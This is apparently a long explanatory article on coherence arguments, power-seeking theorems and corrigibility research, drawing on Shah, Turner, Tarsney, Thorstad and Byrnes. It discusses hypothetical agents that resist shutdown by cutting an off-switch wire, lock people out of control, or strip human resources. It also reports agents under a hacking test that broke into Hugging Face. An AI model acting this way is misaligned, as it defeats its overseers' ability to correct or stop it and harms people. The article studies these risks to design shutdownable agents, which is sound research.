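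The repair is to pay nothing after the first act of disobedience. If $h_k$ is the history before step $k$ and $a_k$ is the action at that step, the utility earned at step $t$ becomes

$$U_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi \text{ takes action } a_k \text{ after } h_k \text{ for every } k \le t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the example, the obedient agent still gets 1 and the disobedient agent gets 0. The repair works in general because an agent that first disobeys at step $k$ has earned $k-1$ points and will never earn another. An obedient agent in the same situation also has $k-1$ points before that step, and it earns at least one more because it obeys at step $k$.

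Shah had assumed a run that never ends. In that case, with a fixed discount below 1, the original form is good enough because disobedience can't make the run longer. The repaired form resembles the lamp rule "once on, never off again" and needs one extra bit of memory to record whether the agent has ever departed from the policy.

### Outcomes described finely enough

Philosophers had discussed the problem long before in work on human choice. Shah later said that James Dreier's "Rational Preference" (1996) contains nearly all the technical content of his own post.

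The Allais paradox illustrates the difficulty. Many people would rather have $1 million for certain than a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people would rather have a 10% chance of $5 million than an 11% chance of $1 million. Together these choices violate independence, because both options in the first pair include an 89% chance of $1 million, and replacing that part with nothing in both gives the second pair.

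Someone who chooses this way has a natural defence. Winning nothing is bitter after turning down a certain million, but not in a gamble that would probably have failed anyway. If these are two different outcomes, the choices no longer violate independence. Dreier discusses this move under the name "fine individuation", which means describing outcomes in enough detail that the apparent inconsistency disappears. A ranking of whole histories takes this as far as possible, because it treats any two histories that differ at all as different outcomes.

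The defence is reasonable in this case, but people could use it in every case. Suppose someone chooses onion over pineapple, then pineapple over mushroom, then mushroom over onion, on three separate occasions. They can say that they turned down "pineapple when the alternative was onion" and accepted "pineapple when the alternative was mushroom", which are different options. To show that their preferences are circular, an observer would have to know how they rank those two options against each other. No behaviour could reveal that, because nobody can ever face a choice between them.

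Dreier concludes that fine individuation threatens to make the axioms trivial, at least for anyone who judges by behaviour alone. His solution is to ask people what they had in mind. Someone who says that pineapple pizza is the same option whatever else is on the menu can't then excuse inconsistent choices by saying that a different menu made it a different option. This works only to the extent that the answer is honest and well informed.

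He also thinks "maximize expected utility" is misleading advice. Someone who obeys the axioms is already maximizing expected utility, while someone who breaks them has no utility function to maximize. Better advice would be to attend to the axioms themselves.

One could try to rule out the excuses by allowing only states as outcomes. If the robot's twitches leave no trace, all eight sequences end in the same state, so no preference over final states can favour LRR over the others. But a robot that is indifferent between all states still has no reason to avoid twitching. Real twitches also leave traces, because they warm the motors and wear down the bearings. Shah therefore doubts that using only states is enough to make the argument work, unless states are described coarsely, including only features that people care about.

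Coherence arguments are informative when the situation is described coarsely enough. A bacterium has a limited supply of energy and needs to find food. If it swims in circles between the same two empty patches, it is wasting energy, and a biologist can say so without considering whether it prefers to swim in circles. Shah accepts that the theorems are useful for making predictions in concrete cases where it is obvious what counts as a resource. He objects to an argument that assumes only that the agent is intelligent.

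### What the coherence argument was meant to claim

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, reviewed Shah's post and agreed that no theorem shows that coherent agents must be goal-directed. But she doubted that Yudkowsky had ever said otherwise. She read him as claiming only that if an agent is goal-directed, it must maximize expected utility, and that expected utility is therefore the right mathematics for studying such agents.

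Shah's construction doesn't affect this conditional claim, which begins with an agent that already has a goal. He replied that many readers, himself included, had still taken away the stronger version, and that it needed correcting whether or not Yudkowsky intended it. He had never meant to argue that advanced AI is safe. He thought people would probably build goal-directed agents, and he based this on facts about people and engineering.

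Kosoy argued that protecting the world against dangerous AI systems would require sophisticated plans over a long period, and that the ability to produce such plans is almost what "goal-directed" means. Shah replied that Google Maps plans routes without trying to acquire anything. Kosoy considered this a poor comparison, because Google Maps works inside a model of the world that its programmers supplied. An agent that builds its own detailed model will find that money, energy and freedom of action help with almost any task.

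She also didn't think it would help much to have the agent only propose plans and let people carry them out. People who follow a plan they can't understand are doing what the agent would have done itself, and if they can understand the plan, they might as well check it and then let the agent carry it out.

The exchange shifted the argument from theorems to forecasts. When Shah wrote the post, he doubted that reinforcement learning with large neural networks would lead to general intelligence. He later thought it had a better chance, which made him more inclined to expect goal-directed systems, though he still didn't think it was clear that this kind of training produces them.

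### Pressure towards coherence

Grace grants that a coherent agent could behave in any way, but she argues that logical possibility is the wrong standard. Coherence matters if it makes some behaviours more likely and others less likely, even if it rules none out.

She also distinguishes between looking coherent and being coherent. Two couples are sitting in parked cars. The first is happy to sit there and talk. The second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. From outside, both couples are behaving the same way, but the second will probably drive off once they resolve their conflict.

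The same can be true of a single agent. Grace imagines a program called Assistant-Bot that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week. It then agrees to a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a discount of $1 a week for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week, or $52 a year more than for the original membership, and gets nothing for it because they can't attend the morning classes. An observer could suppose that Assistant-Bot enjoys long conversations with the gym's sales program. But if it wants its user to have a better membership and to have money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it has lost something by its own standards and has a reason to change.

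Pressure to behave coherently can also come from outside the agent. A user might refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, while their program buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The program may be coherent on its own, but the user and program together are not, so the user has a reason to correct it. Competition may also favour agents that waste less.

Whether an incentive to become coherent has any effect depends on the agent. AI Impacts lists what has to happen if nobody intervenes from outside:

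- The agent can detect the inconsistency, which may involve many preferences at once.
- The likely loss is large enough to be worth the trouble.
- The agent responds by making its preferences coherent. It could instead conclude that losing money is good, since the loss came from a series of trades that were each good.
- The agent is able to change its own preferences.

Grace then argues that agents under this pressure tend to become more goal-directed. Suppose an agent is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls. Becoming coherent will probably lead it to settle on a single price, such as twelve. It is much less likely to start caring about one exact sequence of trades, or about something unrelated, such as riding a dolphin. It will want roughly what it wanted before, but will work against itself less. An incoherent agent is like a company that alternates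 between three chief executives with different plans and gets less done than it would under any one of them.

Grace presents this as a guess, and it relies on the agent caring about ordinary outcomes from the start. An agent that begins with inconsistent preferences about money or clicks will probably end up with consistent preferences about the same things. Grace accepts that the argument doesn't obviously apply to something without preferences, such as a random number generator connected to motors. She also doesn't know how strong the pressure is. People still give inconsistent answers to the Allais problem after hundreds of thousands of years, although she notes that computers have sometimes done quickly what took evolution that long.

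### Policies too large to store

Another reply to Shah is that a policy treating every history in its own arbitrary way would need a table with an entry for each history. That table would be as impossible to store as a list of utilities for all histories, so any real agent must follow a policy with a much shorter description.

Requiring an agent to have a short description excludes nearly all of the policies that Shah's construction covers. But as Shah pointed out, it doesn't exclude the twitching robot, because a random number generator is simple. A machine that always picks the option labelled "A" is simpler still. So an agent can be simple enough to build and still not care about outcomes.

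Shah thinks simplicity matters when an agent contains an explicit utility function and uses it to choose actions. The function must be fairly simple for the agent to store it, and he expects simple functions to produce goal-directed behaviour most of the time. But an observer who knows only that some utility function fits an agent's behaviour can't assume that the agent contains an explicit one.

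### Training that grades outcomes

Early in the debate, a commenter said that chess programs had become far better than people without ever trying to shut down other programs on the same computer to free up memory. Another commenter gave a hypothetical example of how a program might learn to do so by accident. If its search uses more and more memory, the operating system may close other programs to make room. The chess program can then search further and play better, so training reinforces the style of play that led there. This could happen even if the chess program had no information about the other programs. The example illustrates how training that rewards only results can reinforce side effects that nobody intended.

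In the second half of 2026, a comment under Shah's post used this kind of process to defend the original money-pump argument. An AI system in training is graded on what it achieves, and running round in circles lowers the grade. Evolution has treated animals in a similar way, which is why their desires look more like a ranking than a loop. Training would remove an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, even though someone can always imagine an agent that has one. The comment cites the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as a sign that real systems pursue results effectively.

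Byrnes answered that the argument needs two parts. The first has to give a reason to believe that the agent cares about outcomes. The second derives the worrying consequences, such as seeking resources and resisting shutdown, for an agent that cares about outcomes and is good at achieving them. Skill alone can't replace the first part, because an agent that wants to ignore the future and act at random could do that perfectly without giving anyone cause for worry.

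He agreed that training provides one good reason. Developers now train models extensively on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as whether code passes its tests, which directly rewards results. Counting arguments about which goals are typical can also support the first part. Byrnes himself strongly expects powerful future systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but he knows of no proof that they must. He considers this remaining gap important because *Consequentialism & corrigibility* tries to use it to design an agent that people can switch off. He also warned against using a definition to close the gap. If "coherent" simply means "effective at bringing about future outcomes", then coherent agents are goal-directed, but the argument is circular.

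What training removes depends on what the grade measures. Suppose an agent earns 1 for finishing a task and loses 0.01 for every step. A pointless loop of three steps lowers its grade by 0.03, and over many runs training will tend to eliminate the loop. If the grade depends only on the finished result and the agent has plenty of time, the loop doesn't lower the grade and can survive. So can any preference about the path that never affects the grade. Some grades also depend directly on the path, for example when people mark down an agent for deceiving them on the way to a correct answer.

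The break-in is a case of inferring preferences from behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face. The intrusion alone would have fitted either a wish to steal the test's answers or a wish to understand how its scoring program worked. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' conduct and reasoning in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026). It concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand the scoring program and were less interested in stealing the answers.

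Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, does not accept that the episode supports the older theory. Arepo criticizes attempts to explain it by instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, and thinks the concept may be too vague to have predicted anything definite about real systems. This criticism applies to the second of Byrnes's two parts. Even if training produces agents that care about outcomes, someone still has to specify which outcomes they care about and work out which means would serve them.

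## The pixel grid: which kinds of utility function favour seeking power

One way to test instrumental convergence is to count how many of all possible goals favour the same move. AI safety researcher Alex Turner developed this approach. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) applied it to agents that maximize a sum of rewards, and proved that in environments with certain symmetries the best policies tend to keep options open. Turner then extended the method to utility functions over histories, using a small world made of pixels. Whether most goals favour staying in control of the pixels depends on what the histories record.

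### Four pixels and fifty steps

Turner imagines an agent that sees a black-and-white image through a webcam. In the smallest version, the image is a two-by-two grid, and all four pixels are off at the start. At each of 50 steps, the agent flips one pixel and then sees the new image. But if it flips pixel 1 at the first step, it "dies", which means that pixel 1 turns on and nothing the agent does afterwards changes the image. If it flips any other pixel first, it can keep flipping pixels until the end.

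An observation history here is the sequence of images the agent sees. If the agent flips pixel 1 first, it sees the same image over and over, so only one sequence can follow. If it flips pixel 2 first, it has 49 moves left with four options each, and every series of moves produces a different sequence of images, so there are 4<sup>49</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup>, observation histories. On a grid of 100 by 100 pixels there would be 10<sup>196</sup>.

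Suppose the agent's utility function ranks only what the agent sees. The one history that follows pixel 1 might be the best, but it is only one of many. As a smaller example, suppose one action leaves 1 possible history and another leaves 15, and we draw a utility for each of the 16 independently from the same continuous distribution. Each history is equally likely to get the highest utility, so the best one is among the 15 with probability 15/16. If the pixel agent had only three moves left after its first, there would be 1 history on the pixel 1 side and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 on the other, and the best history would be among the 64 with probability 64/65.

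### Swapping utilities between histories

Turner's own argument starts from any single utility function and considers its permuted variants, which assign the same numbers to the histories in a different order. It therefore doesn't need a probability distribution.

Suppose only history *d* can follow from flipping pixel 1, while *a*, *b* and *c* can follow from flipping pixel 2. If *d* has a utility of 9 and the others have 5, 2 and 1, the agent should flip pixel 1. But if *d* swaps utilities with *a*, the agent should flip pixel 2, because *a* now has the 9. Swapping *d* with *b* or *c* has the same effect, so each variant that favours pixel 1 has three counterparts that favour pixel 2. Of the 24 ways to assign the four utilities to the four histories, 6 favour pixel 1 because *d* gets the 9, and the other 18 favour pixel 2.

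If *N* histories can follow flipping pixel 2 and only one can follow flipping pixel 1, at least *N*/(*N* + 1) of the variants of any utility function rate flipping pixel 2 at least as highly as flipping pixel 1. This includes ties, since an agent that gives every history the same utility doesn't care which pixel it flips.

The argument also works when the agent loses only part of its control. If flipping pixel 1 first leaves the agent able to flip only pixels 1 and 2 from then on, it has 2<sup>49</sup> possible observation histories, or about 5.6 × 10<sup>14</sup>. The 4<sup>49</sup> histories on the other side contain 2<sup>49</sup> separate copies of that set, and each copy provides a different way to swap utilities. So for every variant that favours the restricted side, at least 2<sup>49</sup> favour the free side.

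Power in this argument means control over which outcomes occur. Turner expects money and social influence to be forms of it, but notes that the theorems don't prove this.

Chance can also block the argument. Suppose that flipping pixel 1 turns on an orange or a purple light at random, while flipping pixel 2 turns on a red, green or blue one. Every plan that flips pixel 1 is then a lottery over two equally likely histories, and every plan that flips pixel 2 is a lottery over three. Swapping utilities can't turn a two-way lottery into a three-way one, so the theorem doesn't apply.

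### Ranking the agent's own actions

An action-observation history includes what the agent did as well as what it saw. In the short version of the grid, with three moves after the first, an agent that has lost its influence can still send commands, even though the image never changes. There are 64 sequences of commands, so 64 action-observation histories can follow pixel 1 and 64 can follow pixel 2. If the utilities are independent draws as before, the best history follows each pixel with probability 1/2.

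The swapping argument leads to the same conclusion. If we pair each history after pixel 1 with a history after pixel 2 and swap their utilities, every variant that favours pixel 1 becomes one that favours pixel 2, and vice versa. The two groups are therefore equally large, and instrumental convergence disappears. The best policy is then some arbitrary sequence of movements, much like those of Shah's twitching robot.

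This result makes the strange assumption that a "dead" agent goes on choosing actions. If the program stops, it sends no more commands, and only one action-observation history can follow pixel 1. The count is then 1 against 64, as it was when the utility function ranked only images. So caring about its own actions isn't enough to make an agent neutral about losing control. The counts are equal only if the agent keeps choosing actions, and caring about them, after they stop affecting anything else.

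One critic objected that such a small change in what the histories record shouldn't matter so much. Suppose someone adds a log of the agent's commands to the state, like the logbook in the reply to Byrnes. Every sequence of commands then leads to a different state, so the counts are equal and instrumental convergence disappears. Yet nothing anyone cares about has changed. Turner accepted the count but replied that the goals people want to give an agent don't usually depend on such a log. The original imbalance remains among utility functions that ignore it. He also pointed out that the log would have to keep recording commands after an explosion had destroyed the agent, which an ordinary security camera couldn't do.

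Both of them were right about the mathematics. Whether instrumental convergence occurs depends both on the environment and on which utility functions one includes in the count.

### Ranking states

Now suppose the agent gets a reward for each state, the last image on the grid stays there forever, and the agent maximizes its average reward per step. The first 50 steps then don't affect the average, which depends only on the last image.

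Turner counts 1 possible final state after pixel 1 and 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 after pixel 2, so at least 16/17 of the variants favour pixel 2. But 16 is too high if the agent must flip exactly one pixel at every step. After 50 flips, an even number of pixels must be lit, which is true of only 8 of the 16 images, so the lower bound falls to 8/9.

| What the utility function ranks | Possibilities after pixel 1 | Possibilities after pixel 2 | Share of variants that favour pixel 2, if there are no ties |
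|---|---|---|---|
| Final states | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| Observation histories | 1 | 4<sup>49</sup> | All but about 3 in 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Action-observation histories | 4<sup>49</sup> | 4<sup>49</sup> | 1/2 |

A ranking of observation histories is path-dependent, but it favours keeping control much more strongly than a ranking of final states does. So path-dependence alone doesn't make an agent less inclined to seek power.

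For objectives based on rewards, Turner and his co-authors also give power a numerical definition. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, presents it as

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $R$ is a reward function, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the discounted total reward that the best policy earns from state $s$ onwards. The definition subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over the reward functions that someone considers possible, and the fraction in front converts the total into an amount per step.

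Suppose an agent can move to any one of *k* states and must then stay there forever, and that each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent's power is the average of the highest of *k* draws, which is *k*/(*k* + 1). Its power is 0.5 with one state available and about 0.89 with eight.

### A universe where resources help by assumption

In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had already proposed a different model, which Thorstad describes in detail. They divide the universe into regions, and the agent can move resources from one region to another. The agent's utility is the sum of every region's utility at every step.

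Their main example is the Bit Universe, in which each region contains bits that are each 1, 0 or X. The agent gains one unit of energy by turning a 1 into an X, and can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1 in any region. The agent gives each region a weight and tries to maximize the weighted number of 1s.

Suppose humanity lives in a region with weight 2, and another region has weight 5. The agent loses 2 points per step when it uses up a 1 in the human region, but the energy creates a 1 worth 5 points in the other region. The agent therefore strips the human region of its 1s, even though it cares about that region somewhat. If the human region has the highest weight, the agent takes energy from elsewhere and fills the human region with 1s, whether or not the inhabitants want them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent doesn't leave the human region alone in either case.

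The pixel grid derives the value of control by counting possible goals, whereas the rules of the Bit Universe make energy useful from the start, because energy from any region can improve any other and the agent doesn't mind where the energy comes from or how it is obtained. The Bit Universe clearly shows how an agent that cares a little about people could still take their resources, but it can't show that most goals would lead an agent to do this.

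Thorstad points out that designers could give the human region a large weight. They might also make the agent averse to risk, put an upper limit on its utility, or forbid certain trades. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the outcome to be bad anyway, because human preferences are complicated and the agent's are independent of them. That may be true, but it is an assumption about what designers can achieve and doesn't follow from the model.

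### Are real goals like random ones?

Nobody creates an agent by assigning random utilities to histories, so a count of all possible utility functions predicts behaviour only if real goals resemble random ones in the relevant way.

An experiment in computer chess shows that the effect can occur in a real program. Chess programs usually look several moves ahead and score the positions they reach. Even when the scores were random, programs that searched deeper consistently beat those that searched less. A move that leaves many legal replies leads to more random scores, and the highest of many scores is usually higher than the highest of few. The program therefore tends to keep its pieces mobile, which is also a good way to play chess. This is called the Beal effect. The reasoning is the same as in the 15/16 calculation, and it doesn't require perfect play. But the experimenters chose to make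 the scores random, so we can't infer from the result which goals developers will produce.

Real goals must also be short enough to store. Researchers often model this by halving a goal's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. Shah suggested that Turner's result would still hold under this weighting. One can take the description of a simple utility function that favours pixel 1 and add an instruction to make a particular swap, which gives a variant that favours pixel 2.

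But the instruction has to specify which swap to make. If there are 64 possible swaps, this takes 6 bits, which divides each variant's probability by 64. The 64 variants together are then no more probable than the original function, and they are less probable once the description also includes enough about the environment for the swap to make sense. Shah withdrew the argument. Simple goals may still favour keeping control, but finding out would require examining the simple goals themselves.

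Thorstad objects to using "most" without further argument. An agent that is unsure about its own rewards already weighs the possibilities by its own probabilities, so the number of permuted variants doesn't affect what it does. The count matters only to an outsider who thinks the designers could just as easily have produced any of the other variants, but designers try to avoid most of them.

He gives the example of someone who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Under the true moral ranking, helping her is best. Shuffling the four values at random makes helping best only a quarter of the time, but that is no reason to expect a decent person to harm her. The example is fair, since anyone who knows that an agent has decent values should take that into account. But people who worry about advanced AI doubt that developers can reliably produce such values, and Turner's theorem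 doesn't address that question.

Thorstad also shows how much the count depends on the environment. He replaces the single state in which an agent is shut down with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent can move around and count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If agents would in fact go, designers could make them harmless by offering them Dreamland. But perhaps a sophisticated agent would realize that the different ways of counting sheep are much alike, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what it values.

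Turner had answered a similar challenge about the game Pac-Man. The challenge was that most reward functions would favour losing to a ghost if losing counted as a vast number of different states. He replied that the number of states is fixed by what the program can observe, and the program observes only one game-over screen. This reply settles the count for a program that already exists, but it doesn't apply to Dreamland, because Dreamland actually changes what the agent can reach and observe.

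Even an agent that values power needn't want enough of it to endanger people. As Thorstad notes, most people find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank to get it. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humanity could reduce an agent's options by leaving fewer others for it to interact with.

### Turner's change of mind

In May 2023, Turner added a note to his post about the pixel grid. He still thought its narrow technical claims were correct, but he now considered it "practically irrelevant to alignment", mainly because he had treated the reward function as the agent's goal. In practice, rewards are signals that developers use to adjust a neural network during training. A program that gets points for escaping from mazes may learn habits that work well in mazes without having points as its goal. Its policy is also unlikely to be optimal.

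Turner had already tried to relax the assumption of optimality in a 2022 paper with Tadepalli. They consider decision procedures of several kinds, some optimal, some random and some that learn from experience. They call a procedure retargetable if changing its settings can direct it towards different outcomes. If most of the outcomes require power, most settings will direct a sufficiently retargetable procedure towards power. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that changing the rewards in training would change an advanced agent's internal goals in a similar way. Thorstad replies that this is a conjecture about training and needs its own evidence.

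Turner later said he had been wrong to defend the study of optimal policies. He still thought the theorems offered interesting insights about agents that plan with an internal utility function, which may differ from the reward function used in training. His retraction doesn't affect the proofs, but it removes the inference from "most reward functions favour power" to "most trained agents will seek it".

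In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he went further and denied there was good evidence that future language models would become an existential threat without anyone directing them towards a large-scale task. He still worried about people who turn models into agents and give them such tasks, about misuse by states, and about competitive pressure to automate economic decisions.

### What can be predicted without knowing the goal

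Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to identify what is right in the idea of instrumental convergence. He considers a "random agent" that maximizes expected utility and whose utilities come from an unknown distribution. The distribution treats all outcomes alike and gives some probability to every region of possible utility assignments, but none to complete indifference. Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities are independent or that the goals of real AI systems are random.

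If one action offers every lottery that another does, plus at least one more, a random agent is more likely to take the first. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it. Having more money or computing power might come close to this, because it can improve the agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is. Survival often fits too, if a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same lottery as if it had been destroyed. But most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so they rarely meet either condition exactly.

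Comparisons like Turner's allow one to relabel the outcomes before checking whether one set of lotteries contains the other. Tarsney shows that a set can be larger in this sense without being more attractive. Suppose one action gives outcomes A, B and C with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and another lets the agent choose between lotteries with probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels A and B turns the first action's lottery into one of the two that the second action offers, so the second action has the larger set. An agent that prefers A to B will still take the first action, and one that prefers B to A will take the second. A random agent is therefore equally likely to take either, because the extra lottery only appeals to agents that would have chosen the second action anyway.

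Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. One action lets the agent rule out any one of them and face equal chances of the other three. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the others.

| Agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
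|---|---|---|
| 0 for one outcome, 1 for the other three | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1 for one outcome, 0 for the other three | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easy-to-please agent wants protection against the one bad outcome, while a hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Nobody can say which action gives more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

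This matters less when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every agent that maximizes expected utility would find that attractive, unless it would do very well without it or getting it would have very serious downsides. If many agents hold each other in check, seeking power carries risks and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet life, so we can predict much less from a general tendency to value power.

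An agent can also have power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

Tarsney's main results leave out any preferences agents have about their own actions. If such preferences were included, no form of power could be almost certain to attract every agent, because an agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power might refuse it in any situation. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, and agents might still favour seeking power on balance.

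This is compatible with Turner's even count for action-observation histories because the two cases involve different kinds of agent. In Turner's case, every sequence of commands has its own arbitrary utility, which outweighs any concern for outcomes. Tarsney's agent cares about outcomes and also has some attitude towards seeking power. Developers can deliberately try to make that attitude an aversion.

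## The agent that can be switched off: preferences about the path taken

An aversion to seeking power concerns how an agent reaches its goal as well as where it ends up. The plainest example of a preference about the path is an agent's attitude to its off switch. A corrigible agent neither resists nor seeks shutdown or correction by its overseers. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* uses the term in a narrow sense, for an agent that does not tamper with its off switch, repairs the switch if it breaks, and never presses it or persuades anyone else to press it. The shutdown problem is to build an agent that behaves like this and is still useful.

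### Why ranking final states leads to resistance

Suppose an agent makes paperclips and ranks histories by how many paperclips exist at midnight. It thinks it is equally likely to work all day, which would leave 100 paperclips, or to be switched off at noon, which would leave 40. It can also cut the wire to the switch, which takes as long as making five paperclips. Leaving the wire alone gives 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70 paperclips on average, and cutting it gives 100 − 5 = 95, so the agent cuts the wire. The agent isn't hostile to its overseers, but what they wanted at noon doesn't affect its ranking, which depends only on the number of paperclips at midnight.

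If a faster machine would take over after a shutdown and bring the total to 150, the agent would instead want to press the switch itself. It would have no reason to prevent or cause a shutdown only if the totals with and without one were exactly equal.

Making people's control part of the final state does not solve the problem. An agent that wants many paperclips at midnight and also wants people to be in charge at midnight could lock everyone out at nine in the morning, run the factory without interruption and return control at one minute to midnight. Byrnes distinguishes "the humans will ultimately wind up in control", which permits this plan, from "the humans will remain in control", which rules it out.

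| Are people in control? | In control at the end | In control throughout |
|---|---|---|
| yes-yes-yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes-no-yes | 1 | 0 |
| yes-no-no | 0 | 0 |

The first two histories end the same way, so a final-state preference can't distinguish between them. A preference about remaining in control has the same form as the lamp rule. One extra bit of memory could again turn it into a final-state preference, but the agent might tamper with the bit, just as it might tamper with the logbook.

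Another proposed fix is to have the agent want whatever future its overseer would want. Byrnes warns that this might not make the agent corrigible either. It might resist shutdown, kill the overseer and take apart their brain to find out exactly what they preferred, and then bring that future about.

### A paperclip maker that scores each plan twice

Byrnes therefore proposes an agent that has preferences about both the final outcome and the path taken to it. The agent gives each plan it considers two scores. One measures how well the plan fits the concept "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe", and the other measures how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". The agent combines the scores, for example in a weighted average, and carries out the plan with the highest combined score.

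Suppose it is considering three plans, and both scores run from 0 to 1:

| Plan | Paperclips | Humans remain in control | Average, equal weights | Average, paperclips weighted 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run one factory and leave the switch alone | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Seize the world's steel and hand back control in 2100 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.78 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With equal weights, the agent runs its factory, but with a weight above 0.72 on paperclips, it seizes the steel. If the paperclip score had no upper limit, enough paperclips would outweigh any loss of control, whatever the weights. Multiplying the scores works better in this case and gives products of 0.6, 0.095 and 0. Byrnes leaves room for "something more complicated" than an average, and much of the agent's safety depends on what that is.

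He thinks scoring plans this way is ordinary. A person's idea of going to a football game includes what they do first, what happens there and how they expect to feel afterwards, and people use such ideas to choose plans all the time.

The design also partly addresses the worry that the agent might remove its own concern for human control, or build a successor that lacks it. To do either deliberately, the agent would first have to plan it, and the plan would score badly on whether humans remain in control. For the same reason, a plan to repair a broken off switch should score well. Byrnes admits that this doesn't cover changes the agent makes by accident.

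### What the sketch leaves open

The sketch leaves out how the agent learns the two concepts and what it does in strange situations where they break down. Byrnes expects an advanced AI to learn abstract concepts much as people do, from books and videos. If the associations that make up a concept no longer all hold, the agent could notice and either rate the plan lower or ask a person what was meant. He calls the question of how to handle such situations important, hard and open, but knows of no argument that it dooms the approach. He is also not certain that "the humans remain in control" is exactly the right concept. He thinks a combination might be better, perhaps including "I'm being helpful" or "I'm behaving in a way that my programmers intended".

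One commenter on the post considers the proposal too abstract to assess. If it works, the commenter argues, Byrnes should be able to write a mathematical utility function for "the humans remain in control" in a toy environment, perhaps one that resembles a measure of human empowerment. The commenter adds that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of the early work on corrigibility took place, tried harder and more concretely without finding a solution. Byrnes presented his version as obviously simplified, so the commenter is asking for work he had not claimed to have done.

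A toy version of the rule is easy to write if control means only that the switch works. In the paperclip example, the function could equal 1 if the wire is intact at every hour and 0 otherwise. But the agent could keep the wire intact and persuade the operator never to press the switch. To capture this problem, a toy world would need a model of a person whom the agent can mislead and a definition of misleading, which is much harder to write down than the condition of a wire.

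Another concern is competitiveness, since an AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about human control. Byrnes accepts this but doesn't regard it as a flaw in the design. An AI that wants humanity to flourish is also less powerful than one free to remove all the oxygen from the atmosphere to keep its machines from rusting. His agent can still invent things, fix its own code and carry out long plans, and people with the same mixture of preferences have invented rocket engines. He worries more that making the details reliable might require extra precautions, such as human supervision, that slow the agent down. His reply shows that such an agent could be very capable, but not whether developers in a race would choose to build it, a question he places mostly outside technical safety research.

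### Earlier work already used histories

Byrnes first presented his proposal as a departure from earlier research, which he described as looking for a corrigible utility function over future states. A commenter pointed out that this description was wrong. *Corrigibility*, the 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, defines utility over triples of an action, an observation and a second action. The paper's scenario has only three steps, so each triple is a complete history. In Armstrong's own paper on what he calls indifference, the reward function also takes histories as input.

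Byrnes accepted the correction and amended his post. He still thought that Yudkowsky and Soares expected powerful AI to care purely about the long term, which another commenter disputed. Either way, the 2015 paper's difficulties can't come from ignoring the path taken.

The method it examines is utility indifference. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, describe this as adding a correcting term to the agent's utility so that it always expects as much from shutdown as from carrying on. Let $a_1$ be the first action, $o$ the observation of whether anyone has pressed the switch, and $a_2$ the second action. With one utility function $U_N$ for normal work and another $U_S$ that rewards shutting down, the combined function is

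$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{if nobody has pressed,}\\ U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+c(a_1) & \text{if someone has pressed,}\end{cases}$$

$$c(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press},a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press},a_1].$$

In the paperclip example, let $U_N$ be the number of paperclips, and let $U_S$ be 1 if the agent shuts down when told to and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent leaves the wire alone, the correction is 100 − 1 = 99. If someone then presses the switch, shutting down is worth 1 + 99 = 100 and carrying on is worth 99, so the agent obeys. The correction therefore makes the agent expect 100 before noon whether or not anyone presses the switch, an exact equality that would otherwise be a coincidence. Cutting the wire would leave it with 95, so it has no reason to cut the wire or to press the switch itself.

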